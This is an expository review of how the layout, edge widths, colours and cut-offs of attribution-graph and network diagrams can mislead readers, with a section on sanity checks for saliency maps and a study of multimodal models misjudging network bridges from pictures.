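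These students had all just finished a course that emphasised networks in organisations, so some knowledge of the subject didn't protect them from being misled by placement. McGrath and colleagues concluded that a clear drawing must place directly connected nodes close together where possible. The interactive attribution graph can't follow this rule because its columns and rows are fixed. A tight cluster there may just be a word with many active features rather than a group of features that work together.

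### Whether top and centre mean important

To study importance more closely, Huang and colleagues recruited 27 computer science postgraduates with no experience of social networks, and analysed the answers of 24. The students looked at drawings of a network showing who asked whom for advice in a 14-person auditing team, and ranked the three most important people. The researchers drew the network in five styles, each in one version with few crossing edges and one with many, and changed the names each time so that the students would not recognise it.

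The correct answer came from the Katz status score, which depends on how many people seek someone's advice and how important those people are. It adds up paths of every length, giving longer ones less weight, so it closely resembles the influence score. The top three people scored 1.00, 0.66 and 0.57, and the fourth scored only 0.19, so the network had a clear right answer.

Almost all the students said only the actual relationships should count, but about 85% also said the layout had affected their answers. Most wanted important people at the top, and some suggested the centre. They strongly preferred the hierarchical style, in which height on the page shows status.

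The students' accuracy didn't match their preferences. Among the drawings with few crossings, they answered least accurately with the hierarchical one, and they answered most accurately overall with a freely arranged drawing that had many crossings. Huang and colleagues suspect that the hierarchical drawing crowded the arrows together at the top and bottom of each node, which made their directions hard to see. Students also spent less time on it, perhaps because its order seemed obvious. The differences in accuracy weren't clear enough to establish that one style is better for judging importance.

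The study is often useful as evidence that people associate the top and centre with importance, but that evidence comes from questionnaires. One leading question, asked after the researchers had explained the drawing styles, was whether students were "apt to consider those in the center or on the top" more important. The 1997 experiment is better evidence that position changes judgments, because it compared answers about the same network in different arrangements.

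In a larger experiment, McGrath and Blythe showed 133 business students the official organisation chart of an auditing team and then its advice network, and asked how each person's power differed between the two. One version of the advice network put the most important people at the top and the other put them in the centre. The choice made no overall difference to accuracy, though it did matter in combination with animation between the two diagrams. This result counts against the idea that any change of layout will mislead people. But both versions gave important people a prominent position, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a minor person gets one.

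Both studies also used the same 14-person network, from a case study by Krackhardt, so the general claim that readers overrate nodes at the top rests on rather narrow evidence. There is stronger evidence that they overrate nodes at the centre.

### Crossings and the paths people follow

Researchers have studied crossing edges far more than central positions. Zhang, Gröne and colleagues (2025), who tested crossings in three-dimensional graphs, trace this work to experiments by Purchase. In one experiment, Purchase compared ten drawings of one small graph, varying five visual properties that included symmetry and the number of crossings. Reducing crossings lowered errors and saved time more than changing any of the other four properties. Later experiments suggested that the benefit depends on the graph's size and density.

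Most tasks in this research involved tracing a path, such as finding the shortest route between two nodes. Edge crossings matter much less when people don't have to trace anything. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, extra crossings made groups harder to find but had no significant effect on how well students identified important people.

Huang (2008), in *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout*, tracked the eyes of 16 people as they read six drawings. Three of these showed a graph with 32 nodes. The path people had to find stayed in the same place, while the rest of the graph moved so that other edges crossed the path at different angles or not at all. The median time to find the path was 6.8 seconds without crossings, 14.7 seconds with crossings near right angles and 29.4 seconds with crossings at small angles. Nobody made a mistake, but at the small angles people's eyes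 slowed and moved back and forth, apparently because they were unsure which line to follow.

Finding the most connected node was also harder in the drawings with crossings. The share of wrong answers rose from zero in the first drawing to 25% in the third. Huang attributes this to the narrow gaps between edges where they met the nodes, because the task required counting edges rather than following them. Readers of a circuit schematic could easily misjudge how many inputs a box has if many arrows enter it at almost the same point.

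The other three drawings revealed what Huang calls *geometric-path tendency*, the habit of first following edges that head towards the target. In one drawing, the shortest route between two nodes had three edges but went well out of the way, while a four-edge route ran close to the straight line between them. When the researchers highlighted the two end nodes, 15 of the 16 participants searched the more direct-looking route first. Three never gave the right answer, in some cases because they missed the correct route.

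This habit could matter for schematics that run from a prompt at the bottom to an answer at the top. A reader who wants to know how a word affects the answer will probably follow the arrows that go straight up, and may notice a path through a box at the side late or not at all. An author can make one mechanism look like the main route by drawing it as a vertical line and the other as a detour, without changing any connections. This can happen unintentionally, because authors naturally put the path they understand best in the clearest position.

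Crossings are probably a smaller problem in circuit diagrams. A schematic has few enough boxes that its author can remove most of the crossings. Readers can't trace the edges of the interactive graph by eye, but they can use its list of connected nodes instead. The risk is greatest in a static picture of a pruned graph with perhaps a hundred nodes, which has too many crossings for readers to follow the edges and no list to consult.

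### What readers bring to the picture

Diagrams in research papers usually come with an explanation. In *Evaluating Effects of Background Stories on Graph Perception*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested how such explanations affect what people see. They showed 70 participants drawings of 12 real networks. Half the participants first read a story of 70 to 120 words about each network, such as one explaining that a karate club had split into two camps. Both groups saw the same drawings, with grey nodes of equal size.

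The stories changed which areas people selected as interesting and how well they identified communities, but had no significant effect on how well they found highly connected nodes or bridges. This suggests that an explanation mainly influences where readers look and what they group together, and that they can still count connections for themselves. If a paper describes three paths before showing its schematic, readers will probably see three paths, even if another division of the boxes would fit the arrows equally well.

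Readers also invent their own rules for interpreting a layout when nobody has explained it. Choe, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 18 researchers in social science and human–computer interaction to explore maps of academic papers connected by citations in *Fields, Bridges, and Foundations*. Each map started from papers the researcher had chosen and grew to about 100 papers. Participants could switch between three layouts, which were identified only by brief names such as "connectivity emphasized". Each participant saved about ten papers and later recorded why they had looked interesting and whether they had proved useful.

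Many participants assumed that papers close together covered similar topics. This is sometimes true, because the most popular layout pulled together papers that cite each other, but it isn't reliable. Other assumptions had even less basis. One participant expected older papers in the middle of a cluster and newer ones outside, and two thought that the rows of a ranked layout showed similarity to their starting papers.

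Papers chosen by following citations were generally more useful than those chosen by position. A paper picked because it lay on a chain of citations between two others had about 3.9 times the odds of being useful, calculated from the regression that Choe and colleagues report. Papers picked because they sat in the space between two clusters seemed to have lower odds, though this result wasn't statistically significant. Participants chose their own methods and judged usefulness themselves, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Still, they were researchers looking for papers in their own fields, so they had good reason to choose and judge papers carefully.

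In the one exception, some participants used the rows of the ranked layout to judge how early or late a paper came in the development of a topic. This raised the odds of a useful choice almost as much as following a chain of citations did. Reading position seems to help when position has a meaning and the reader guesses it correctly. The rows of an interactive attribution graph have a fixed meaning, so a reader who knows it can safely use them to tell early features from late ones. But that reader would be wrong to treat the distance between two boxes in a schematic as a measure of how strongly they interact.

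### When a language model reads the diagram

Language models that accept images can also read diagrams, and layout can affect their answers even more than it affects people's. *Visualization Biases MLLM's Decision Making in Network Data Tasks* (Brand, Förster and colleagues, November 2025) tested two such models on 200 artificial networks. Each network consisted of two densely connected parts, joined by one edge in half the networks and by two edges in the other half. The models had to decide whether the network contained a *bridge*, which here means one edge whose removal would split the network in two.

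Every question included all the connections in a table of zeros and ones. Some versions also included a picture: a grid of black and white squares showing the same table in a helpful order, a circular layout with the nodes on a ring, or a *spring layout*, which pulls connected nodes together and pushes others apart. The table below shows how often each model answered that there was a bridge.

| Input | GPT-4.1, bridge present | GPT-4.1, no bridge | Qwen2.5-VL, bridge present | Qwen2.5-VL, no bridge |
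|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 24% | 28% | 83% | 82% |
| Text and grid | 78% | 78% | 94% | 96% |
| Text and circular layout | 12% | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| Text and spring layout | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The models' answers depended almost entirely on the picture. For each type of input, they gave nearly the same answers whether or not the network had a bridge, so their overall accuracy was about chance, between 47% and 53%. The spring layout probably suggested a bridge because it shows two tight clusters with a thin connection between them, and a connection of one line looks much like a connection of two. In the circular layout, the same lines are hard to pick out among the many others.

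On average, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL each stated as much confidence when wrong as when right. GPT-4.1 chose the highest of five confidence levels in 78% of trials and Qwen2.5-VL in 69%. With the spring layout, both models always chose the highest level for networks that had a bridge, which someone who tested only those networks might have mistaken for good judgment.

Both models are now well behind the best available, and the researchers didn't allow them to run code. A current model that wrote a short program to check for bridges would get every answer right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what today's models can do with a graph, but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's impression of a picture.

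For circuit diagrams, the risk depends on whether the model receives an image. Layout can't influence the grouping method of Patel and colleagues, which uses only written descriptions. It can influence a model that is given a screenshot or asked to review a paper that contains a schematic. Adding the connections as text may not help, since Brand and colleagues did that in every trial. It would be safer to give the model the graph file and have it calculate which nodes are connected and how strongly.

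### How much applies to circuit diagrams

None of these experiments used circuit diagrams or tested interpretability researchers, so any claim about how layout affects those researchers' conclusions is an inference. The evidence is limited even for ordinary network diagrams. Bae, Cave and colleagues write in *Bridging Network Science And Vision Science* (2025) that perception research has neglected network diagrams and that most designs still rely largely on intuition.

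The closest comparison may be with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Grabinger and colleagues (2023) used eye tracking and questions to study how people perceive these graphs, and Zhang, Gröne and colleagues report that layout made a difference there too. This suggests that position can affect readers even when a diagram has arrows.

Several habits could plausibly carry over to schematics. A central box may seem more important, and neighbouring boxes more closely related, because whoever draws the schematic chooses the positions and readers have no scale to check them against. Regular arrangements could also make boxes seem equally important. According to *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (Saket, Simonetto and colleagues, 2014), placing nodes around a circle tends to have this effect. In the acronym schematic, the three initials appear as three similar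 paths, which may be one reason why the weak "say _A" step looks as necessary as its neighbours.

The association between height and importance is less likely to carry over directly to circuit diagrams. In a social network diagram, vertical position has no meaning of its own, so readers can take the top of the page to mean status. In most circuit diagrams, height indicates closeness to the output, and an experienced reader will know that. Such a reader might still overrate the features just below the answer, because their labels often contain it. A box labelled "say DAG" seems to explain the output "DAG", although much of the computation happens in the features that supply the letters.

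Labels are probably the most important difference between the social networks and circuit diagrams. The names in the social networks didn't indicate anyone's importance, so readers had only the edges and the layout to go on. The boxes in a circuit diagram have descriptions, and a reader who understands them may rely less on position. But this only helps if the descriptions are right, and relying on them could also make a reader less likely to check the arrows.

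Expertise may also reduce the influence of position. Huang and colleagues suspect that position influences experts less than novices because experts can use what they know about the network and how it is drawn. They didn't test this, and the evidence from other groups is mixed. The students who sorted bank employees had studied networks, and the researchers who explored citation maps knew their own subjects well, yet both groups relied heavily on position. However, neither group had long experience with the kind of diagram they were reading, unlike people who make attribution graphs every week.

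Those researchers can also check a schematic against the interactive graph, which participants in the social-network experiments couldn't do. Readers from outside the field see only the schematic, so they are the most likely to be misled.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could take a graph whose boxes they have already ablated, draw it in several arrangements and ask other researchers to rank the boxes by how much each ablation would change the output. Each participant should see only one arrangement, because they might recognise the graph in a second one, and disguising it by changing the labels, as Huang and colleagues did with names, would also change its meaning. If "say _A" rose in the rankings whenever it moved to the centre, the layout would be misleading experts too. Testing language models and people from outside the field as well would show whether the groups make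 the same mistakes.

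## How edge thickness, colour and cut-offs are read

The person drawing a circuit diagram converts each edge weight into a line with a width, a colour and perhaps some transparency. Readers then try to infer the weights from the lines by eye, usually without knowing the conversion rule.

### What current tools draw

Hanna and colleagues write that their library opens graphs in the same browser interface as Anthropic's original papers. The interface's stylesheet, a file on Transformer Circuits Thread that sets how parts of the page look, has no rule for the width, opacity or colour of an edge. In the graph file format that Neuronpedia publishes, each link must have a source, a target and a weight, such as 12.96, but there is no field for its appearance. The script that draws the graph must therefore set each edge's appearance from its weight. Someone looking at a screenshot can't tell from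 the stylesheet or the file format whether that script uses a fixed scale or gives the largest edge in view the maximum width, and so can't assume either.

The stylesheet is more informative about nodes. A node the user has clicked gets a magenta outline 1.5 pixels wide, and one the user has pinned to the subgraph pane gets a black outline 1.8 pixels wide. These outlines record the researcher's selections, so the nodes that stand out in a screenshot may be the ones someone had already decided were important. The subgraph pane also shows a supernode's features as small circles in a row, so a box with six features tends to be wider than a box with one.

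The meaning of a colour can change between figures, even within one paper, so readers have to learn it again for each figure. In their schematic for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues use light brown for the final-digit path and dark brown for the low-precision path. The shades only tell the paths apart, but a reader used to maps on which darker means more could take the low-precision path for the stronger one. In their figures of intervention results, an orange outline marks boxes where they expected an effect, which is easy to mistake for an effect they measured. In their bar charts of connections between features, green means positive and purple means negative.

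*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) does state what edge thickness means. In its diagrams of circuits from an image classifier, a thicker edge means a higher score for the connection between two neurons. The caption identifies the score but gives no scale for converting thickness into a number, so readers can compare edges within the figure but not across figures.

### Two circuits with the same thickest edge

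Designers often fit edge widths to the data in each figure. For example, a general-purpose network notebook on Observable, a site for sharing interactive charts, makes the weakest edge in the data 0.25 pixels wide and the strongest 8 pixels wide, with the others in between.

Suppose the largest edge is 0.60 in one circuit and 0.06 in another. If each diagram's edge widths are scaled separately, both edges appear 8 pixels wide, although one is ten times as strong. The table uses a slightly simpler rule, in which a weight of zero has zero width.

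| Edge | Weight | Width when each figure has its own scale | Width on a shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First circuit, strongest | 0.60 | 8 px | 8 px |
| First circuit, second | 0.30 | 4 px | 4 px |
| Second circuit, strongest | 0.06 | 8 px | 0.8 px |
| Second circuit, second | 0.03 | 4 px | 0.4 px |

With separate scales, the two figures look identical, so a reader comparing the same behaviour in two models would probably conclude that both rely on the mechanism equally.

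The notebook's actual rule can also mislead within a single figure, because it assigns the thinnest line to the weakest edge instead of to a weight of zero. If a figure has edges with weights of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, their lines are 0.25, 4.1 and 8 pixels wide. The widest line is 32 times as wide as the thinnest, but its weight is only 1.2 times as large. *Linear scales*, from the documentation for the widely used charting library D3, defines these scales as y = mx + b and recommends them because they preserve proportional differences. Equal steps in weight do give equal steps in width here, but the scale preserves ratios only when b is zero, and in this figure b is −38.5.

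If an interactive graph rescales line widths to the largest edge in view, hiding the 0.60 edge widens the 0.30 edge from 4 pixels to 8. The remaining connections would then appear to get stronger when a researcher tightens the filter.

### Long lines and overlapping lines

Even when an edge's width is proportional to its weight, its area also depends on its length. An edge 400 pixels long and 2 pixels wide covers 800 square pixels, while an edge 100 pixels long and 4 pixels wide covers 400. The longer edge has half the weight but twice the area, so a reader who judges importance by the amount of ink will pick the wrong edge. In the interactive graph, an edge's length depends on the tokens and layers of its two nodes, so an effect that reaches across the whole prompt is drawn with more ink than an equally strong effect between neighbouring nodes.

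Showing weight by both width and opacity exaggerates differences in weight. If both are proportional to weight, an edge with half the weight has half the width and half the opacity, and so a quarter of the ink for the same length. An edge with a tenth of the weight has a hundredth of the ink and may be invisible. Overlap has the opposite effect and can make a bundle of weak edges look like one strong edge, because two lines at 50% opacity along the same route produce a line at 75%, and four produce one at 94%.

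Edge width also can't show whether an effect is positive or negative. In the five-node example used earlier, X raises the answer's logit by 10 and Y lowers it by 9.5, but in a single colour both would appear as thick lines leading to the answer. Using green and purple for the two signs solves this on a screen. On a black-and-white printout the colours may turn into similar greys, so it would be safer to give negative edges a different arrowhead too.

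### The step at a cut-off

A cut-off turns a small difference in weight into the difference between a line and no line. Suppose a figure draws line width in proportion to weight, with a weight of 0.60 at 8 pixels, and leaves out everything below 0.100. An edge of 0.101 appears as a line 1.35 pixels wide, and an edge of 0.099 doesn't appear at all. Between two visible edges, a 1.35-pixel difference in width represents a weight difference of 0.101, about fifty times the actual difference here. Starting the scale at the cut-off, as the Observable notebook would in effect do, shrinks the step to 0.25 pixels but distorts the ratios between all the other edges.

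In an attribution graph, the cut-off applies to edge scores, but the graph file stores edge weights. If a drawing sets line width in proportion to the stored weight, an edge close to the cut-off can appear as a thick line. An edge's score is its normalised weight multiplied by its target's influence score. Suppose one edge has a weight of 1 and supplies all the input to a node with an influence score of 0.5, while another has a weight of 12 and supplies all the input to a node with an influence score of 0.02. Both normalised weights are 1, so the edge scores are 0.5 and 0.02. The second line would be twelve times as wide as the first, although its edge is much closer to being cut.

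Readers of an interactive graph can undo only some of this. Hanna and colleagues' example code prunes edges at 0.95, stricter than the library's default of 0.98, before creating the files that the browser opens. Neuronpedia's format includes an influence value for each node, so that the viewer can filter nodes again, but not for each edge. Loosening the filter in the browser can't restore edges that were left out of the file.

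### One arrow between two boxes

Grouping features into supernodes combines many edges into one arrow, and the arrow's thickness depends on how they are combined. Suppose a source supernode has three features and a target supernode has two. Each source feature supplies 20% of the first target feature's input and none of the second's.

| Rule for the six possible edges | Result | Width if 0.60 is 8 px |
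|---|---|---|
| Add them all | 0.60 | 8 px |
| Add over sources, average over targets | 0.30 | 4 px |
| Average them all | 0.10 | 1.3 px |

The middle rule is the formula from Ameisen and colleagues given earlier, assuming that both targets get the same share of their input from outside their box. It is a reasonable compromise because a plain sum grows whenever either box gets bigger, while a plain average hides the combined effect of features that work together. But it makes the arrow's thickness depend on which other features share the target's box. If the researcher moves the second target feature out of the box, the thickness doubles to 8 pixels even though the network hasn't changed.

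Opposite signs can cancel here too. Contributions of +0.30 and −0.30 give no arrow if the signs are kept, but an arrow 8 pixels wide if they are dropped. A caption therefore needs to state both the rule and how signs are treated.

### How accurately people read widths and shades

In their classic study *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) asked people to judge what percentage one value in a chart was of another. People were most accurate when they could compare positions along a common scale, as with bars that start from the same line. They were less accurate with angles and with lengths that had no shared starting point. Cleveland and McGill ranked area below length, and shading and colour saturation lower still, but they based those rankings on theory and earlier research because their two experiments didn't test them. In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock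 (2010) repeated the work with online participants and found much the same order. They also tested area, which people judged less accurately than position.

These experiments used ordinary charts, but it is fairly safe to infer that the results also apply to the arrows in a circuit diagram, because arrows are harder to compare than bars. They lie at different angles in different parts of the page, and their widths may span only a few pixels. On the shared scale above, edges of 0.30 and 0.33 differ by 0.4 pixels. Readers can probably use thickness to separate strong edges from weak ones, but not to reliably rank edges of similar strength.

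*Visualizing Weights of Graph Edges*, a web demonstration of ways to draw weighted networks, takes a similar position from a designer's point of view. Readers can compare values roughly from coloured edges and exactly from printed numbers, but comparing them precisely by eye requires a common baseline, which objects with fixed positions on the page don't have.

### Fixed scales and printed values

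A fixed scale solves the problem of the two identical figures. It suits normalised weights best, because they can't exceed 1, whereas raw weights have no upper limit and can differ greatly between models. The drawback is that weak circuits become hard to see. The strongest edge of the second circuit would shrink to 0.8 pixels. Making width proportional to the square root of the weight would widen it to 2.5 pixels, but then a tenfold difference in weight would look like a threefold one. If an author prefers a separate scale for each figure, a legend showing the weight of one reference line would at least let readers see that the scales differ.

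If weights are printed, readers don't have to estimate them from thickness or colour, and the interactive interface seems designed to show them. Its stylesheet includes 9-pixel grey labels for weights in the subgraph pane and a column of aligned numbers for the list of connected nodes. The labels are pale enough to vanish when someone shrinks a screenshot to fit a paper. Authors also need to state whether each number is a raw weight, such as 12.96, or a share of the target's input.

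Too many numbers make a figure harder to take in. In *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?*, Chu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,800 images from 349 people. A moderate amount of text made images seem simpler, but beyond a certain point more text made them seem more complex. These results support labelling only a few important arrows in a circuit diagram, though they don't show how many, and the ratings measure impressions rather than how accurately people read the values. *Visualizing Weights of Graph Edges* also reduces clutter by printing each number in the colour of its edge, so readers can ignore the numbers and see the overall pattern.

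In the same ratings, Chu and colleagues found that the perceived complexity of network diagrams depended largely on the share of pixels lying on outlines. Thin and thick lines both have two outlines, so drawing weak edges more thinly may reduce clutter much less than removing them. An author who wants a readable figure therefore has a good reason to remove weak edges, as long as the caption gives the cut-off.

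### Bar charts and matrices

Another option is to move the exact comparison out of the diagram. *Visualizing Weights of Graph Edges* adds a bar chart that lists the edges by weight and links each bar to its line. Readers can then compare the weights against a common baseline, which the network lacks.

Ameisen and colleagues use bars in this way for a feature that promotes the names of games. They first ranked its connections by *virtual weight*, the part of a connection's strength that stays the same on every prompt. Many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games, because two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for how strongly the features are active together, many more of the top connections made sense, including some with extremely small virtual weights. They plotted both numbers side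 by side. A network diagram with one width per edge could have shown only one of these numbers, and would have looked quite different depending on which. Bars don't show paths, however, so they can only accompany a diagram.

A matrix can replace the node-link diagram. Each column stands for a source, each row for a target, and the shade of the cell where they meet shows the weight. All cells are the same size, so a connection doesn't take up more ink when its nodes are far apart, and no connections cross. A weak connection can be shaded faintly instead of being removed by a cut-off.

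*Weighted Graph Comparison Techniques for Brain Connectivity Analysis* (Alper, Bach and colleagues, 2013), which Saket and colleagues mention, reports a controlled experiment on how well people can compare two weighted networks. Participants did better with matrices than with node-link diagrams, the usual drawings with nodes and lines. The task is close to what an interpretability researcher does when comparing a circuit across two prompts or two models. It is less like tracing how a word in the prompt affects the answer, which requires the reader of a matrix to find a cell, move to the column of its target and repeat this for every step.

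Size also limits the use of matrices. Signals in an attribution graph only move forward, so n nodes can have at most n(n − 1)/2 connections, each of which needs a cell. The security-group graph would need up to 1,485 cells in its 55-node version and up to 27,730 in its 236-node version. A schematic with ten boxes needs at most 45, few enough to print a number in each. Matrices may therefore work better for schematics than for full graphs, perhaps placed beside the usual drawing. They still depend on how the author grouped the features and combined their edges, and without printed numbers they rely on shading, which people read less precisely than position.

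### Marking uncertain edges

None of these remedies shows whether an edge would survive a different pruning threshold. An author could draw edges that appear at only some settings as dashed lines, following the stability scores that Parekh proposed. But if the gaps are as long as the dashes, a dashed edge 4 pixels wide uses only as much ink as a solid one 2 pixels wide, and readers may mistake it for a weak edge. Fading the line causes the same confusion if opacity already represents weight. A small symbol beside the line would keep strength and uncertainty separate, but readers would have to learn another mark.

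## What sanity checks showed about saliency maps

Drawing an explanation well doesn't help if the explanation has little to do with the model. Researchers found this problem with *saliency maps*, pictures that mark the parts of an input said to have driven a model's output. If a network classifies a photo as a bird, for example, the map might brighten the pixels around the beak and wings.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps would look different if the network had learned nothing useful.

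### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. After each step, the researchers made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map. This *cascading randomisation* took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photo classifier. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

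For its second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised arbitrary labels and can only guess on new images. If a map explains how images relate to their labels, it should therefore differ from the map for a network trained on the true labels. The test used handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

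| Method | How it scores a pixel | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes as the pixel changes | Changes (pass) |
| GradCAM | Combines gradients with activity in the last convolutional layer | Changes (pass) |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Keeps its shape, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a blank image, times the pixel's difference from that image | Keeps its shape, but the signs change |
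| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values discarded on the way back through the network | Hardly changes (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Hardly changes (fail) |

Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, then to the same network with entirely random weights. The two saliency maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

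The researchers measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels' scores, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness, and the fourth, HOG, compares the directions of local edges. Pure noise scored close to zero on all four.

The similarity measures didn't always match the judgment of whether a method passed. On Inception v3, GradCAM's SSIM values were as high as those of the two failing methods, but Adebayo and colleagues counted GradCAM as a pass.

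### Why a random network can draw a bird

A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, and this alone can make its gradient map trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this happens in a network with a single filter.

For example, a row of pixels might have brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right. At each position, a unit multiplies the pixel by 2, its left neighbour by −1 and its right neighbour by −0.5, then adds the results. The unit outputs this total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of all the units' outputs.

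In the flat areas every unit is active, and each pixel's gradient is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the last dark pixel, the unit's total is 2 − 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so it switches off. The gradients of its three input pixels then become 1.5, −1.5 and 1. The map is uniform except for a mark at the boundary, even though the weights are arbitrary and untrained.

Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers. They also compared several maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, and found them strikingly similar. A viewer who already knows that the photo shows a bird can easily take the bird's outline in a map as evidence that the network recognised it.

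Some methods that pass the sanity checks also leave outlines in their maps after randomisation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Randomisation changes SmoothGrad's map a great deal, but the result looks like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise.

### When the eye and the metric disagree

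Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave the most confusing results. The bird from the input image remained visible in their maps after several blocks of weights were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose four pixels score +4, −3, +2 and −1 in the trained network and +4, +3, −2 and −1 in a random one. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, the correlation is 0.2. A map that shows absolute values as brightness would look the same for both networks, while a map with separate colours for positive and negative values would show that two pixels had changed sign.

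This comparison entered the debate because of an objection to an earlier workshop paper. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to how the researchers had processed the maps.

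Besides the missing signs, they pointed to the black background of the handwritten digits. When the blank comparison image is black, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. About 80% of a typical digit image is black, so two maps of it with unrelated positive scores elsewhere still have a rank correlation of about 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got almost the same correlation, 0.424, by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The remaining similarity therefore came from the image itself, which the method multiplies into every map.

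Scaling also hid that the sum of the raw scores approached zero as the network became random. The software stretched each map to fill the full range of brightness, so a map whose scores summed to almost zero could look as strong as the original. Sundararajan and Taly added that none of this proves integrated gradients trustworthy.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the multiplication in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. For Inception, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. But for a language model that classified film reviews, the maps became dissimilar after randomisation with or without the multiplication. This is probably because a word enters the model as a long list of numbers with no visible outline, and summing the scores over that list lets positive and negative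 values cancel. A method may therefore fail the sanity check on photos but pass it on text.

### Whether the method or the test is at fault

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images had skewed the results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. The map for a random network that responds to outlines will highlight it too, so the two maps will match even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

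They therefore designed tasks that a trained network can solve only by using a particular part of the image. In one, the network distinguished whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. In another, each input contained two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted that photo, while the random network's maps highlighted both. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient.

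These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. On ordinary images, though, a user still couldn't tell a trained network's map from a random network's, so the method isn't safe to use there. Yona and Greenfeld worry that their redesigned test is so easy to pass that it won't help anyone choose between methods.

The results also depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scored maps from three detectors on how clearly they changed under randomisation. Guided backpropagation got 7 points with one detector and 1 with another. The first detector has none of the units where guided backpropagation normally discards negative values, so the method worked like the plain gradient. With the second, the randomised maps contained a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM,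 even though the centre of the pattern had moved.

#### Why noise does well

The most serious criticism of the test comes from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which compared it with an occlusion test. The occlusion test replaces the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measures how far the class score falls. Over 1,000 images, guided backpropagation, which had looked worst in the randomization test, found regions that affected the class score more than those found by the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients.

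This is partly because the randomisation test favours noisy maps. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and a map of random dots doesn't vary with anything, so its SSIM is low and it gets a nearly perfect score on the test. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which probably helps them pass.

The order of randomisation also matters, because starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and their strongest signals tend to stay influential. For example, two channels might have activations of 10 and 1 and get random weights from the same normal distribution. When the stronger channel's contribution is positive, the weaker channel's contribution is at least as large only about 3% of the time. An accurate map should therefore keep highlighting many of the same regions.

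Binder and colleagues also randomised one layer in a network whose *skip connections* carry signals around each layer. The network's scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly related to the original scores, so a good explanation should not change much either.

This criticism applies most to comparisons made partway through the randomisation and less to the X-ray example, in which every weight was random. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the model's parameters, but recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

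### What a pass or a failure means now

Passing a sanity check shows that a saliency map responds to the network's weights. This is necessary for explaining a particular trained network but far from sufficient, since a method that drew random dots would also pass. Two papers from July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and *GeoXplain* (a system for explaining weather models), both describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

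Failing a sanity check means that the map, as displayed and measured, is poor evidence about what this network learned from this kind of data, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights in every case. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a review of the debate, that passing on a numerical measure doesn't help a user who sees no difference between the maps.

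Researchers still use the test routinely, but its result depends heavily on how the maps are compared. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical image classifier that produces its own maps. The maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the tenth of image patches ranked most important in each overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

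*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for its own method. Randomizing the last three layers left rank correlation at about 1.00 and HOG at 0.99 but lowered SSIM to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

The choice of which layers to randomise can also reverse a result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) found a correlation of 0.92 after randomising only the fourth layer, but 0.02 after randomising from the top layer down to the fourth.

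Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages maps over noisy copies of the input. The second checks whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random, instead of using similarity measures.
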